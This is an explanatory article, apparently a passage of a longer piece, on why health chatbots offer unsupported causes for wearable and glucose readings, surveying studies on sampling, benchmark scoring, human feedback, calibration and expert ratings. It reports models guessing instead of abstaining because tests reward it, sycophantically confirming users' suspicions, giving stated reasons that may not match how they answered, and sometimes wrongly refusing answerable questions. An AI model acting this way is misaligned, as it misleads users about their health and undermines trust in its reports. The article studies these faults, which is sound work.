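Most chatbots sample each next piece of text, so likelier pieces appear more often but less likely ones can appear too. Suppose that, given the woman's question and data, 45% of the model's answers would give stress as the cause, 30% alcohol and 25% a late meal. If she asked twice with the same data, the probability of getting the same cause both times would be 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25², or about 36%, so she would get different causes almost two-thirds of the time.

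Those percentages are the chances that the model writes each answer, not the chances that stress, alcohol or a late meal lowered her HRV. A developer could make the software always choose the most likely text, and it would then answer "stress" nearly every time, with no more evidence that stress was the cause.

A language model can give different answers when asked the same factual question repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model does not know enough to support any of them. Explanations of HRV probably vary in the same way. One health chatbot changed a reporter's heart-health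 grade when he repeated his question.

Developers can use the variation to catch some guesses. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice, and withheld both answers if they conflicted. This reduced wrong answers on all four. The check would help less with the woman's question, because agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct when that explanation is very common in health writing. A model that attributed every low HRV to stress would pass the check even when stress was not the cause.

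### Why guessing pays

One remedy is to train models to answer "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than leaving a blank whenever there is any chance of being right. Developers use scores on such tests to choose between models and training methods, so over time they select for guessing.

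The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose the examiner wants an answer only when the chance *p* that it is right exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, but the 2026 article gives 3.) An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, on average. At 60% the average is −0.6, so "I don't know" is better. At 80% it is +0.2, so answering is better. Under the ordinary rule, the 60% answer would have averaged 0.6 and beaten "I don't know".

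OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives results for two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The table applies three penalties to those results to show how much the rule matters.

| Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always "I don't know" |
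|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

The model that was wrong three times in four scores slightly higher on accuracy alone. Most well-known tests use accuracy or a similar measure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

The 2026 experiment shows the same conflict in practice. When GPT-5 had to withhold conflicting answers, its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. With a penalty of one point per error, the check raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Kalai and colleagues also told the four models the scoring rule in advance. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they scored below the zero they would have earned by always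 answering "I don't know".

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models. This is direct evidence that rewards affect guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from benchmark scores. Most of the researchers behind the argument that benchmarks encourage guessing worked at OpenAI, which knows how companies choose models but also has an interest in presenting hallucination as a problem caused by the whole field's tests.

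The argument doesn't apply directly to the woman's HRV because nobody recorded the cause of her low reading, whereas a trivia question has an answer key. Li and colleagues point out that in medical records generally, several things change at once and others go unrecorded, so the question of what caused a change often has no definite answer. A developer who wanted to deduct three points for each wrong cause would not know which causes were wrong.

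Li and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 100 people. Their software generates each reading from a baseline, some carry-over from earlier days, the effects of recorded events and random noise. If an invented user takes up jogging on day 45, the software lowers their resting heart rate and stores the size of the change, so an examiner can mark an explanation right or wrong. Developers could use such data to penalise bad guesses, but a model that did well would have learned to recover the software's rules, and real bodies may follow different ones.

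### What human raters reward

Developers can still train a model on answers they can't mark as right or wrong. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This has made chatbots much more useful, and it reduces some kinds of hallucination, such as common misconceptions. But a rater who reads two explanations of someone's HRV can't tell which is true and must judge by other qualities.

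*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on earlier research, reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the model learns this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), citing work by Sharma and colleagues, reports that human raters also prefer responses that agree with them. If the woman asks, "Was it the argument with my sister?", an answer that confirms her suspicion would probably please her more than one that explains why the ring's readings can't show the cause. Another user with the same readings could suspect the wine and receive equally warm confirmation.

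Both works repeat earlier findings about chatbots in general, so the effect on health coaches is a reasonable prediction rather than a measured result. An older test does show that later training can damage calibration. In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right before that training, but less closely afterwards (Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts). It isn't clear from this test whether human preferences in particular caused the damage.

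However, companies can also instruct raters to reward honest admissions of uncertainty, and OpenAI's published rules for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. But telling raters to prefer the correct explanation is of little use if they can't identify it.

### Asking the model for its reasons

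If the woman asks the chatbot why it named stress as the cause, it could reply that her calendar showed a long meeting, her resting heart rate was up and she went to bed late. The model generates this reply after an answer that already contains the word "stress", so it is likely to list facts that fit stress whether or not they affected the first answer. The reply may therefore not describe how the model reached that answer, even though it sounds as if it does.

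Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models' stated reasons can seem plausible without accurately reflecting the evidence or the process behind an answer. Their audit did not test this. A user can test it roughly by removing the meeting from the information provided and asking again several times, each in a new conversation, because answers vary. If the chatbot still attributes the reading to stress just as often, the meeting probably had little effect on the first answer.

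Written reasoning can still improve an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Anyone can check that reasoning against the word. The woman can check that the meeting was in her calendar and that her heart rate was up, but she has no similar way to check the claim that the meeting lowered her HRV.

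Even a perfectly faithful account of the model's reasoning would not establish what caused her reading. It might show that the meeting led the model to write "stress", but that would explain only the model's answer.

### What code fixes and what it leaves open

Many health chatbots now use code for their calculations. In the Google prototype, the model writes a plan listing the measures, dates and statistics to use, then writes a program to carry it out. If the program crashes, the system sends the error message back to the model, which tries again until the code runs.

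For the woman's question, a program can calculate that an HRV of 46 is 1.4 standard deviations below her average, list the nights when it was as low, and compare her HRV after evenings with and without wine. The program will do the arithmetic correctly every time, while a language model working only in words may make mistakes. Experts also rated versions of the prototype with such tools more highly for some tasks.

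The retry loop catches only code that fails to run. A program that mistakenly analyses Wednesday night, or counts an evening with no entry as an evening without wine, will still run. Heydari and colleagues therefore judged the plans separately, using a checklist of criteria that included a suitable time frame, enough data, and appropriate statistical tests. A good plan might prevent the system from basing a conclusion on three evenings with wine.

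Suppose the plan is sound and the woman has a long record. The program calculates that her HRV averages 52 after the 20 evenings with wine and 61 after the 70 without. This comparison is far more useful than a remark based on one night, but correct arithmetic does not remove confounding. If she has wine at every late dinner and at no other time, the data cannot separate the effect of wine from the effect of eating late.

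## Controlled tests of whether models stay within the data

Researchers can give a language model a fixed set of records, ask it to explain an unusual day, and compare each claim in its answer with those records. They can check whether the records support the cause the model named even if they don't know the actual cause.

### The audit of 14,922 explanations

Zhu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on records from 432 American college students in three studies. StudentLife followed students at Dartmouth for one ten-week term, GLOBEM covered four years at the University of Washington, and CollegeExperience followed another group at Dartmouth for several years. The test used days when a student's activity, sleep or self-reported mood fell at least one standard deviation below their own recent average, which happens fairly often by chance alone. There were 829 such days in the test, 229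 from StudentLife and 300 from each of the other two studies.

Each model received records of the unusual day and the two days before it, at three levels of detail. The first level contained activity, sleep and mood. The second added signs of social contact and phone use, such as calls, conversations and screen time. The third added context, which was the student's classes and deadlines in StudentLife, and location and the university's public calendar in the other two studies.

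The models also received one of two prompts. Both included instructions to explain what "may have contributed" to the day, be honest about uncertainty and not invent evidence. The "open" prompt added gentle reminders, for example to separate observations from interpretations. The "bounded" prompt made such reminders into rules, requiring the models to use only the listed evidence, treat missing values as missing, and hedge when the evidence was limited. Even the open prompt therefore encouraged more caution than a user's question such as "why did I sleep so badly?" would.

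Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano each wrote one explanation for every combination of 829 days, three levels of detail and two prompts, for a total of 14,922 explanations. A fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each explanation beside the evidence and answered sixteen yes-or-no questions. Four questions concerned timing, and three each concerned causes, missing information, confidence, and psychological or medical diagnoses. A "yes" meant the explanation went too far in that respect, so the epistemic overreach (EO) score is the number of "yes" answers divided by 16.

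The table gives average scores under the open prompt, followed by the bounded prompt.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

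A score of 0.168 means the judge answered "yes" to about 2.7 of the 16 questions per explanation, and the bounded prompt reduced that to about 1.6. The 2.7 average is low partly because the models almost never put events in the wrong order, so the four timing questions added practically nothing to the total, and the three questions about missing information added very little. Under the open prompt, the judge answered "yes" to between 29.5% and 39.4% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset, about a quarter of those about confidence, and about a fifth of those about diagnosis.

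When a model failed, it usually described the data correctly and then suggested a cause the data didn't support. One student's mood score had fallen from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. GPT-5-nano described the fall accurately but then suggested unsupported reasons for it, and the judge answered "yes" to seven of the sixteen questions. With the bounded prompt, the same model described another student's very low activity and noted that the student had slept 11.65 hours. It named no cause and scored zero.

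The bounded prompt cut GPT-5-nano's scores by about 60%, which took it from the worst of the three models to nearly the best. It cut Qwen's by 6% to 18%. A developer who tests such instructions on one model can't assume they will work on another.

### More data, more material

The averages offer some support for giving a model more information as a remedy. Under the open prompt, the score fell from 0.164 at the lowest level of detail to 0.125 at the highest in GLOBEM, and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience. It hardly changed in StudentLife.

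But most of the improvement came from Llama, whose score fell from 0.123 to 0.016 in GLOBEM and from 0.131 to 0.016 in CollegeExperience. Qwen improved less, and GPT-5-nano got slightly worse in all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues describe Llama as the more conservative model, and they may be right, but it is also very small and may have responded to a longer prompt by listing the numbers without explaining them. Such an answer would get zero, the best possible score, because none of the sixteen questions covers whether the explanation is useful.

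StudentLife had the most personal context, including each student's own deadlines, and the highest open-prompt scores. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details make it easy to construct a plausible story but don't show that it is true. For example, a Friday deadline can make "academic stress" sound like a finding even if the student finished the essay on Wednesday. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-5-nano's results show a similar pattern. Connecting a calendar to a health chatbot may not by itself make the chatbot's explanations better supported.

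### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers independently scored 100 of the explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, or about one and a half questions, which is more than the average benefit of the bounded prompt. Random disagreement of that size largely cancels out over thousands of explanations, so the benefit is probably real, but the score of any single explanation is imprecise.

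The two agreed on 86.3% of individual questions, but chance alone would produce high agreement because the answer to most questions was nearly always "no". Two people who each said "yes" at random to 15% of the questions would agree about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²).

A bigger gap is that Zhu and colleagues report how well the two people agreed with each other, but not how well either agreed with Claude, which scored the full set. If Claude tended to say "yes" whenever an explanation mentioned stress, all the scores would be too high. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because the same judge scored both, but it would still be biased if Claude gave credit for the cautious phrases the bounded prompt told the models to use.

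The audit also treated the records as accurate. In one GLOBEM case, the data showed an impossible 25.67 hours of sleep in a day. The processing software had labelled this as unusually poor sleep, two standard deviations below the student's average, which contradicts the figure. The best answer would have said that the record looked faulty. GPT-5-nano described the value as anomalous and went on to suggest explanations. The judge marked six kinds of overreach, but the rubric has no question about failing to notice an impossible reading.

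The results come from young Americans at two universities and from small, cheap models, so we can't use them to estimate how often a commercial health coach overreaches. No users read the explanations, so the audit can't show whether anyone believed them.

### Whether a hedge should count

The scores also depend on how strictly Zhu and colleagues treat hedged claims. They count even "may suggest stress" as overreach if the records contain no evidence of stress.

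Some of the overreach that remained under the bounded prompt may come from instructions that conflict with the scoring. The models had been told to explain what *may* have contributed, so a model that offered a possibility had done what it was told. The bounded prompt even recommended the phrase "may suggest". It also prohibited the claim that one thing caused another "unless both X and Y are observed in the data". A model could follow that rule by attributing a recorded low mood to a recorded short night's sleep, and the judge could still mark it down for treating two things that occurred together as cause and effect.

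The judge was also instructed to ignore general knowledge, so a remark that poor sleep can lower mood would count as unsupported. That is the right standard for deciding what this student's records show, but it is too strict a test of whether the remark was sensible.

Hedging improves an answer's score somewhat. "Stress caused this" could get three "yes" marks, for naming an unsupported cause, overstating certainty and hedging too little, while "this may suggest stress" might get only the first. That seems about right, but a better answer would be "Stress, illness, a late party or a flat battery could each explain this, and these records don't show which one did".

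A researcher could test whether a hedged cause is based on a student's data by swapping in another student's records. If the model suggested stress just as often, the suggestion would have come from the question and the model's training, not from the student's data. Zhu and colleagues didn't run this test. They did find that the bounded prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfidence, so the models did more than add "may" to the same sentences.

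### Stronger models, practical questions

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four much stronger models: OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The six scenarios described companies that had adopted AI tools, and each included a correlation that could not establish a cause, for instance because there was no comparison group. Half of the 480 prompts asked for academic scrutiny of the evidence, and half asked for practical advice.

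Okumura counted an answer as cautious enough if it withheld a causal judgment, named a specific obstacle such as confounding, and proposed a further check. The models met this standard in 91.7% to 100% of answers to the academic prompts, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% of answers to the practical prompts. When the prompt asked for concrete recommendations or reasons to support them, only one answer in 200 was cautious enough.

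All four models could therefore recognise weak causal evidence, but they rarely mentioned the problem when someone wanted advice. People who ask a health chatbot why they slept badly usually want advice too. The scenarios were about business, so the exact rates may not carry over to health, where companies train models to be more careful. But the gap was large, and it would matter in health even if it were much smaller there.

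Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical answers "from the perspective of causal relationships". Between 71.4% and 100% of the new answers were cautious. Users can easily try this, although they would nearly be telling the model what was wrong with its answer. A model might raise the same doubts about a well-supported answer.

Neither this experiment nor the audit by Zhu and colleagues can rule out excessive caution, because caution was the right response in every case. A model that refused to name any cause would have scored perfectly on both. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on how models identify causes in text, reports that models tend to identify causes where there are none, but also that Qwen models often answer that there is not enough information when the text contains enough. A possible reason for the first tendency,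 according to the survey, is that writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but seldom write that two events are unrelated.

### Causes that make no difference

Psychologists have a standard way to test whether people see causes that aren't there. They show a series of cases in which the supposed cause makes no difference to the outcome, then ask how effective it is. The measure behind the test is *contingency*:

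contingency = P(effect given cause) − P(effect without cause)

Suppose someone's heart rate variability (HRV) is low on 8 of 20 mornings after a late meal and on 12 of 30 mornings after an early one. The contingency, which is the difference between the two rates, is 8/20 − 12/30 = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so low HRV is equally common after late and early meals. Someone who looked only at the eight low-HRV mornings after late meals could easily see a pattern.

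Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 medical scenarios in which patients were equally likely to recover with or without a treatment. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients and recorded whether each had received the treatment and whether each had recovered. The models then rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective). GPT-4o-mini's average rating was 75.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 33.1. GPT-4o-mini never gave the correct answer of 0, and Gemini, the best of the three, gave it about a fifth of the time.

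Some of these results are less damning than they look. The correct answer was at the bottom of the scale, so any uncertainty or reluctance to use extreme numbers would push the average up. Twenty patients are also too few to prove that a treatment does nothing. With ten in each group and a recovery rate of 40%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so a useful drug could easily show no benefit. Some scenarios also involved treatments that work, such as paracetamol for fever, where a sensible doctor would give more weight to earlier evidence than to a short list of patients.

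Earlier evidence can't explain the ratings of invented treatments, though, because there is none for treatments such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder". The models rated these no lower than real treatments, and if anything slightly higher. Carro and colleagues had no human comparison group, did not ask the models to reason step by step, and used models that are now old.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave three tasks to nine newer models and to 100 people per task. One task described 26 actions by members of a large community and 13 by members of a small one, then asked participants which community they would choose a teammate from. In both communities, 69% of the actions were good, so good behaviour was unrelated to community. People chose the small community 46% of the time, while the models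 chose it 15% of the time on average and GPT-5.2 chose it 12% of the time.

The models' choice has some justification, because 26 actions are better evidence of good character than 13. The researchers also excluded answers that declined to choose, which could include the best answer, that the records are equally good. But when they made the large community's record slightly worse than the small one's, GPT-5.2 still chose the large community 69% of the time.

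Another task is closer to what a health chatbot does. Participants read about events that might be connected, such as a surge of emails and a promotion decision, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34, the nine models 5.37 and GPT-5.2 6.24. GPT-5.2's ratings did vary with the evidence, falling to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection and rising to 6.98 when there was direct proof. But its rating for the ambiguous version was more than 80% of the way from the lower figure to the higher. Newer OpenAI models were no better than older ones; GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44. When Mai and colleagues had the models reason step by step, the models' average fell but stayed 11% above the human one.

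A health app can avoid the simplest of these errors by using code to compare the share of low mornings after late meals with the share after earlier ones, as some apps now do for similar comparisons. The model would then receive the result, which is that late meals made no difference. The emails and the single bad night after a single argument are harder cases because there is nothing to count.

### Benchmarks on wearable and glucose data

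Tests of stronger models on real health data mostly measure whether a model can find and calculate things, but one result from the multiple-choice benchmark by Lee and colleagues bears directly on causes. They asked models how strongly two of a user's measurements were related. Some pairs, such as steps and calories burned through activity, are related almost by definition. Others, such as resting heart rate and stress level, have to be checked in that user's data. The researchers chose pairs with equally strong relationships in both groups.

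| Model | Related by definition | Must be checked in the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2% correct | 15.0% correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 94.2% |

Guessing would score 10%, so GPT-5.4 was barely better than chance on the relationships it could not predict from general knowledge. The margins of error in the second column, which are as large as 16 points, are far too small to explain the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no gap, so the weakness isn't inevitable. When GPT-5.4 could run its own Python code, its overall score rose from 51.2% to 71.3%. Nearly all of the gain was on questions that required calculation. On questions that required a health interpretation, its score rose only from 63.5% to 68.1%.

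Every question in the benchmark has a right answer among its ten options, because Lee and colleagues discarded users whose data were ambiguous. This makes the scoring reliable, but the benchmark therefore can't test whether a model would respond that the data are inconclusive.

In *If Only My CGM Could Speak*, Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about continuous glucose monitor (CGM) data and tested it on records from 19 people with diabetes. Of the 1,710 questions based on interviews with CGM users, 513 could not be answered from glucose data, for example because they depended on insulin records. The system first had to decide whether it could answer each question. It decided correctly 92% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 96% with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

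Those figures are high largely because most of the questions were answerable and both models accepted nearly all of those. Almost all of their errors were on the unanswerable questions. The reported precision implies that GPT-5.2 accepted about 133 of the 513 unanswerable questions, or roughly one in four, and Gemini about 63, or one in eight. A system that accepts such a question may still fail to produce an answer later, but it has missed its best chance to tell the user that the data are missing.

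Another 399 questions are examples of how a causal question can turn into a different one. A user might ask, "How does exercise affect my TIR?", meaning time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The system has no exercise records, so the researchers replaced this with a comparison between 5–7 p.m., when the user might usually exercise, and the rest of the day. The system can calculate this comparison perfectly, but many people also eat dinner and take insulin in the early evening, so the result is weak evidence of how exercise affects TIR. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that these answers are approximate and meant to prompt reflection, but their benchmark marks an answer correct if the number is correct.

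Automatic judges can have a similar limitation. Yang used a language model to rate the "trustworthiness" of answers about synthetic wearable records, and his system averaged 3.8 out of 5 on one set of questions and 4.5 on another. The judge was given only the question and the answer, not the records. It could reward an answer for presenting evidence clearly and linking it to a conclusion, but it could not check whether the evidence was real, as Yang points out.

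### Confidence and accuracy

An explanation can also go wrong by being too sure of itself. Researchers usually measure a model's calibration by sorting its answers into groups with similar confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps according to the size of the groups:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

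Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 45 (75%) are correct, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 28 (70%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 percentage points.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler measure of overconfidence, average confidence minus overall accuracy. For the same chatbot, that is 78% − 73% = 5 points. The figure is smaller because the chatbot was too confident about one group and not confident enough about the other, so the two errors partly cancel. Real models can also be underconfident. On one set of general questions, models reported 80.5% confidence that their estimates were within 20 years of the truth, and 92% of them were.

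Models are usually overconfident when they answer medical questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found this tendency in every model it tested on 2,487 US medical exam questions. The calibration error was below 10% for GPT-4o, over 30% for GPT-3.5 and over 40% for Phi-3-Mini, a small model. The probability that a model assigned internally to its chosen answer was a better guide to whether the answer was correct than the confidence it stated, but chatbot users normally see only the stated confidence.

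*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured models' confidence by how often they repeated the same answer to a clinical problem. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but even the best performers, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, repeated their answers more consistently than their accuracy justified.

Results are worse in settings closer to a conversation with a patient. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their most serious errors, ranging from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. The correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy was at most 0.124, so a patient could learn very little from how sure an answer sounded.

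*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models were more overconfident when they had to write their own answer than when they could choose from a fixed set such as yes or no. A chatbot asked "Why was my HRV low?" has to write its own answer, and the data may not contain a correct one. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) was designed to test this situation, among others, by removing clinical details or the correct option from exam questions.

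### Calibration without an answer key

These figures don't measure how well a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy when it explains a person's own readings. To use the formula, someone must mark each answer right or wrong, and nobody can do that for these explanations.

A single-person trial doesn't quite fill the gap, because it estimates an average effect and not the cause of one reading. But it can test a chatbot's confidence over many readings. For the man whose HRV is low on 16% of mornings without wine and 40% of mornings after it, wine accounts for 60% of the low mornings after drinking. A chatbot that gave wine a 60% chance of being the cause on each of those low mornings would be perfectly calibrated, even though nobody could tell which ones wine had caused.

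The man would have to let a coin toss decide whether he drank on each of about 200 evenings. Even then, if he got exactly those results, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters because of chance variation. That would be enough to show that "95% likely" was too confident, but not to tell whether the chatbot should have said 50% or 70%. A company could narrow the range by pooling trials from many users, but it would then learn about its users in general, not about him.

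Forecasts are much easier to score because the outcome arrives within hours. *GlucoAgent* (2026) describes a language-model system that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead. Adding information other than glucose to its input reduced the typical error by an average of 0.3 to 1.8 mg/dL, depending on the model. That improvement is much smaller than the 25 mg/dL difference between two lunches that a chatbot might confidently attribute to poor sleep. The small improvement doesn't prove that food or sleep hardly matters, since recent glucose readings already reflect some of their effects, and an average over the whole day can hide larger gains after meals. A developer who wants a chatbot to explain glucose peaks could at least check first whether the supposed causes help it predict them.

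## Expert ratings and field trials of health coaches

Experts have rated health chatbots' answers highly in recent studies, and in one study they preferred the chatbot's answers to senior doctors' answers. This is the best evidence in the chatbots' favour, because the raters read whole answers to realistic questions, while the audits described above counted particular faults. But raters can judge only what they can check. A doctor with a patient's glucose graph can check whether an answer quotes the right average and agrees with the guidelines, but not whether it correctly explains why glucose fell on a particular night, because the graph doesn't record the cause.

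### A chatbot and six diabetes clinicians

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, compared GPT-5.1 with six senior diabetes clinicians from British hospitals. They built 12 cases from public continuous glucose monitoring recordings, nine from people with type 1 diabetes and three from people with type 2. They added a written patient profile to each recording, covering treatment, diet, routine and worries. Each clinician answered 12 questions on each of two cases, and the chatbot answered all 144. The same clinicians then rated the answers without being told who had written them, and none rated their own. Each of the 288 answers received ratings from three clinicians, for a total of 864 ratings.

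Ordinary code calculated the average glucose, time in range and other standard statistics, and the researchers checked samples of this arithmetic in a spreadsheet. The chatbot received these figures along with the profile, pictures of the glucose graphs, and two passages from a library of guidelines and educational material. Because it did not have to find or calculate anything itself, it had little chance of explaining data from the wrong night, a mistake that a chatbot working from raw records might make.

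The chatbot's answers averaged 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the clinicians' averaged 3.58. The table shows the average scores for each quality. The last column shows how much the raters agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

| Quality | Chatbot | Clinicians | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 0.32 |
| Actionability | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.32 |
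| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.22 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.21 |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.09 |
| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.10 |

Raters judged the chatbot's and the clinicians' answers about equally safe. They flagged a major concern in 3 of 432 ratings (0.7%) for each, and a minor concern in 9.3% of ratings for the chatbot and 9.7% for the clinicians. Since three people rated each answer, the three major flags for each could concern anywhere from one to three answers. The raters explained 23 of their flags in writing, and 20 of those comments were about the chatbot. Most concerned whether a patient would qualify under National Health Service rules for GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines.

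A chatbot given correct numbers and good reference material can write explanations that specialists like, which matters in a health service where few patients get a specialist's time. It is harder to judge how much better its answers were.

The chatbot's answers were longer than the clinicians', averaging 211 words against 73, but Guo and colleagues found no sign that length explained the scores. Even the wordiest clinician, who averaged 191 words, scored lower than the chatbot. The instructions may have mattered more. The chatbot was instructed to be warm, use plain language, give practical guidance and link its answers to the patient's profile, which covers four of the six qualities on the rating form. The clinicians were told to write in plain English, as they would to a patient. A clinician given the chatbot's prompt might also have scored higher.

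The chatbot's lead was smallest on accuracy and guidelines, where the raters also agreed least. Agreement was measured by the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. For clinical accuracy it was 0.087. Averaging three raters improves this to 3 × 0.087 / (1 + 2 × 0.087), or about 0.22. By the same formula, each answer would need about 42 raters to reach 0.8, a level many researchers would call good, while empathy would need about nine. Agreement on accuracy was low partly because most answers scored 4 or 5, which left little variation between them. One clinician's accuracy rating for one answer is therefore very weak evidence, though the average over hundreds of ratings is still fairly precise.

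The raters agreed even less about which answers were best within each group. For overall quality, agreement was 0.27 across all the answers, but 0.15 among the chatbot's and 0.05 among the clinicians'. Much of the agreement probably came from a shared preference for the chatbot's answers over the clinicians'. The raters could usually tell the two apart, naming the right source in 80.7% of ratings and in 87.5% of those where they committed to a guess. Recognising the source could have biased the scores either way, since some doctors will mark down a machine's answers and others will be impressed by their polish. Several of the clinicians who wrote or rated answers were co-authors of the study.

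### Real glucose, invented patients

Many of the questions were about causes. Seven of the 31 in the question bank contain the word "why", such as "Why do I drop low during the night even when I sleep normally?", and these seven account for 38 of the 144 questions that the chatbot answered. The chatbot had its biggest lead, about one point, on questions about interpreting glucose and its fluctuations, a group that includes 17 of those 38. Within that group, it led by 1.5 points for actionability, 1.4 for empathy and only 0.6 for accuracy.

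The form defined clinical accuracy as correct interpretation of the CGM data and correct use of its numbers. Raters could check this against the summary and the graphs. They could also judge whether a suggested cause was medically sensible, but they could not tell whether it was the right one.

One profile, for example, describes Steven, a fictional 36-year-old graphic designer with type 1 diabetes who spent 7.1% of his time below 70 mg/dL, against a target of under 4%. He notices lows at about three or four in the afternoon, especially on days when he walks or eats lunch late. He also has moderate stress from deadlines and eats heavier meals at weekends. His glucose readings came from a real person, and the researchers drew on some of that person's food and insulin records when they wrote the profile. If a chatbot attributes an afternoon low to a late lunch, a rater can confirm that the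 profile mentions late lunches but can't ask Steven whether he ate late that day.

Steven's own observation, included in the profile, that late lunches and high readings go together gives some support for blaming the late lunch. Nothing comparable supports blaming the deadlines. Yet an answer that blamed them for a high reading on Wednesday could earn credit for personalisation, which the form defined as explicit use of details from the case. An answer that listed several possible causes without choosing one might look generic. In the audit by Zhu and colleagues, blaming the deadlines could have counted as epistemic overreach.

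The clinicians' explanations were just as hard to check as the system's, so the comparison was fair in that respect. Doctors often explain a reading without proof, but in a clinic they can ask what the patient ate. Guo and colleagues tested single written answers, with no chance to ask questions. They recommend the system for explaining patterns and preparing for appointments, but say the results do not support unsupervised use or changes to medication.

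### Google's research agents

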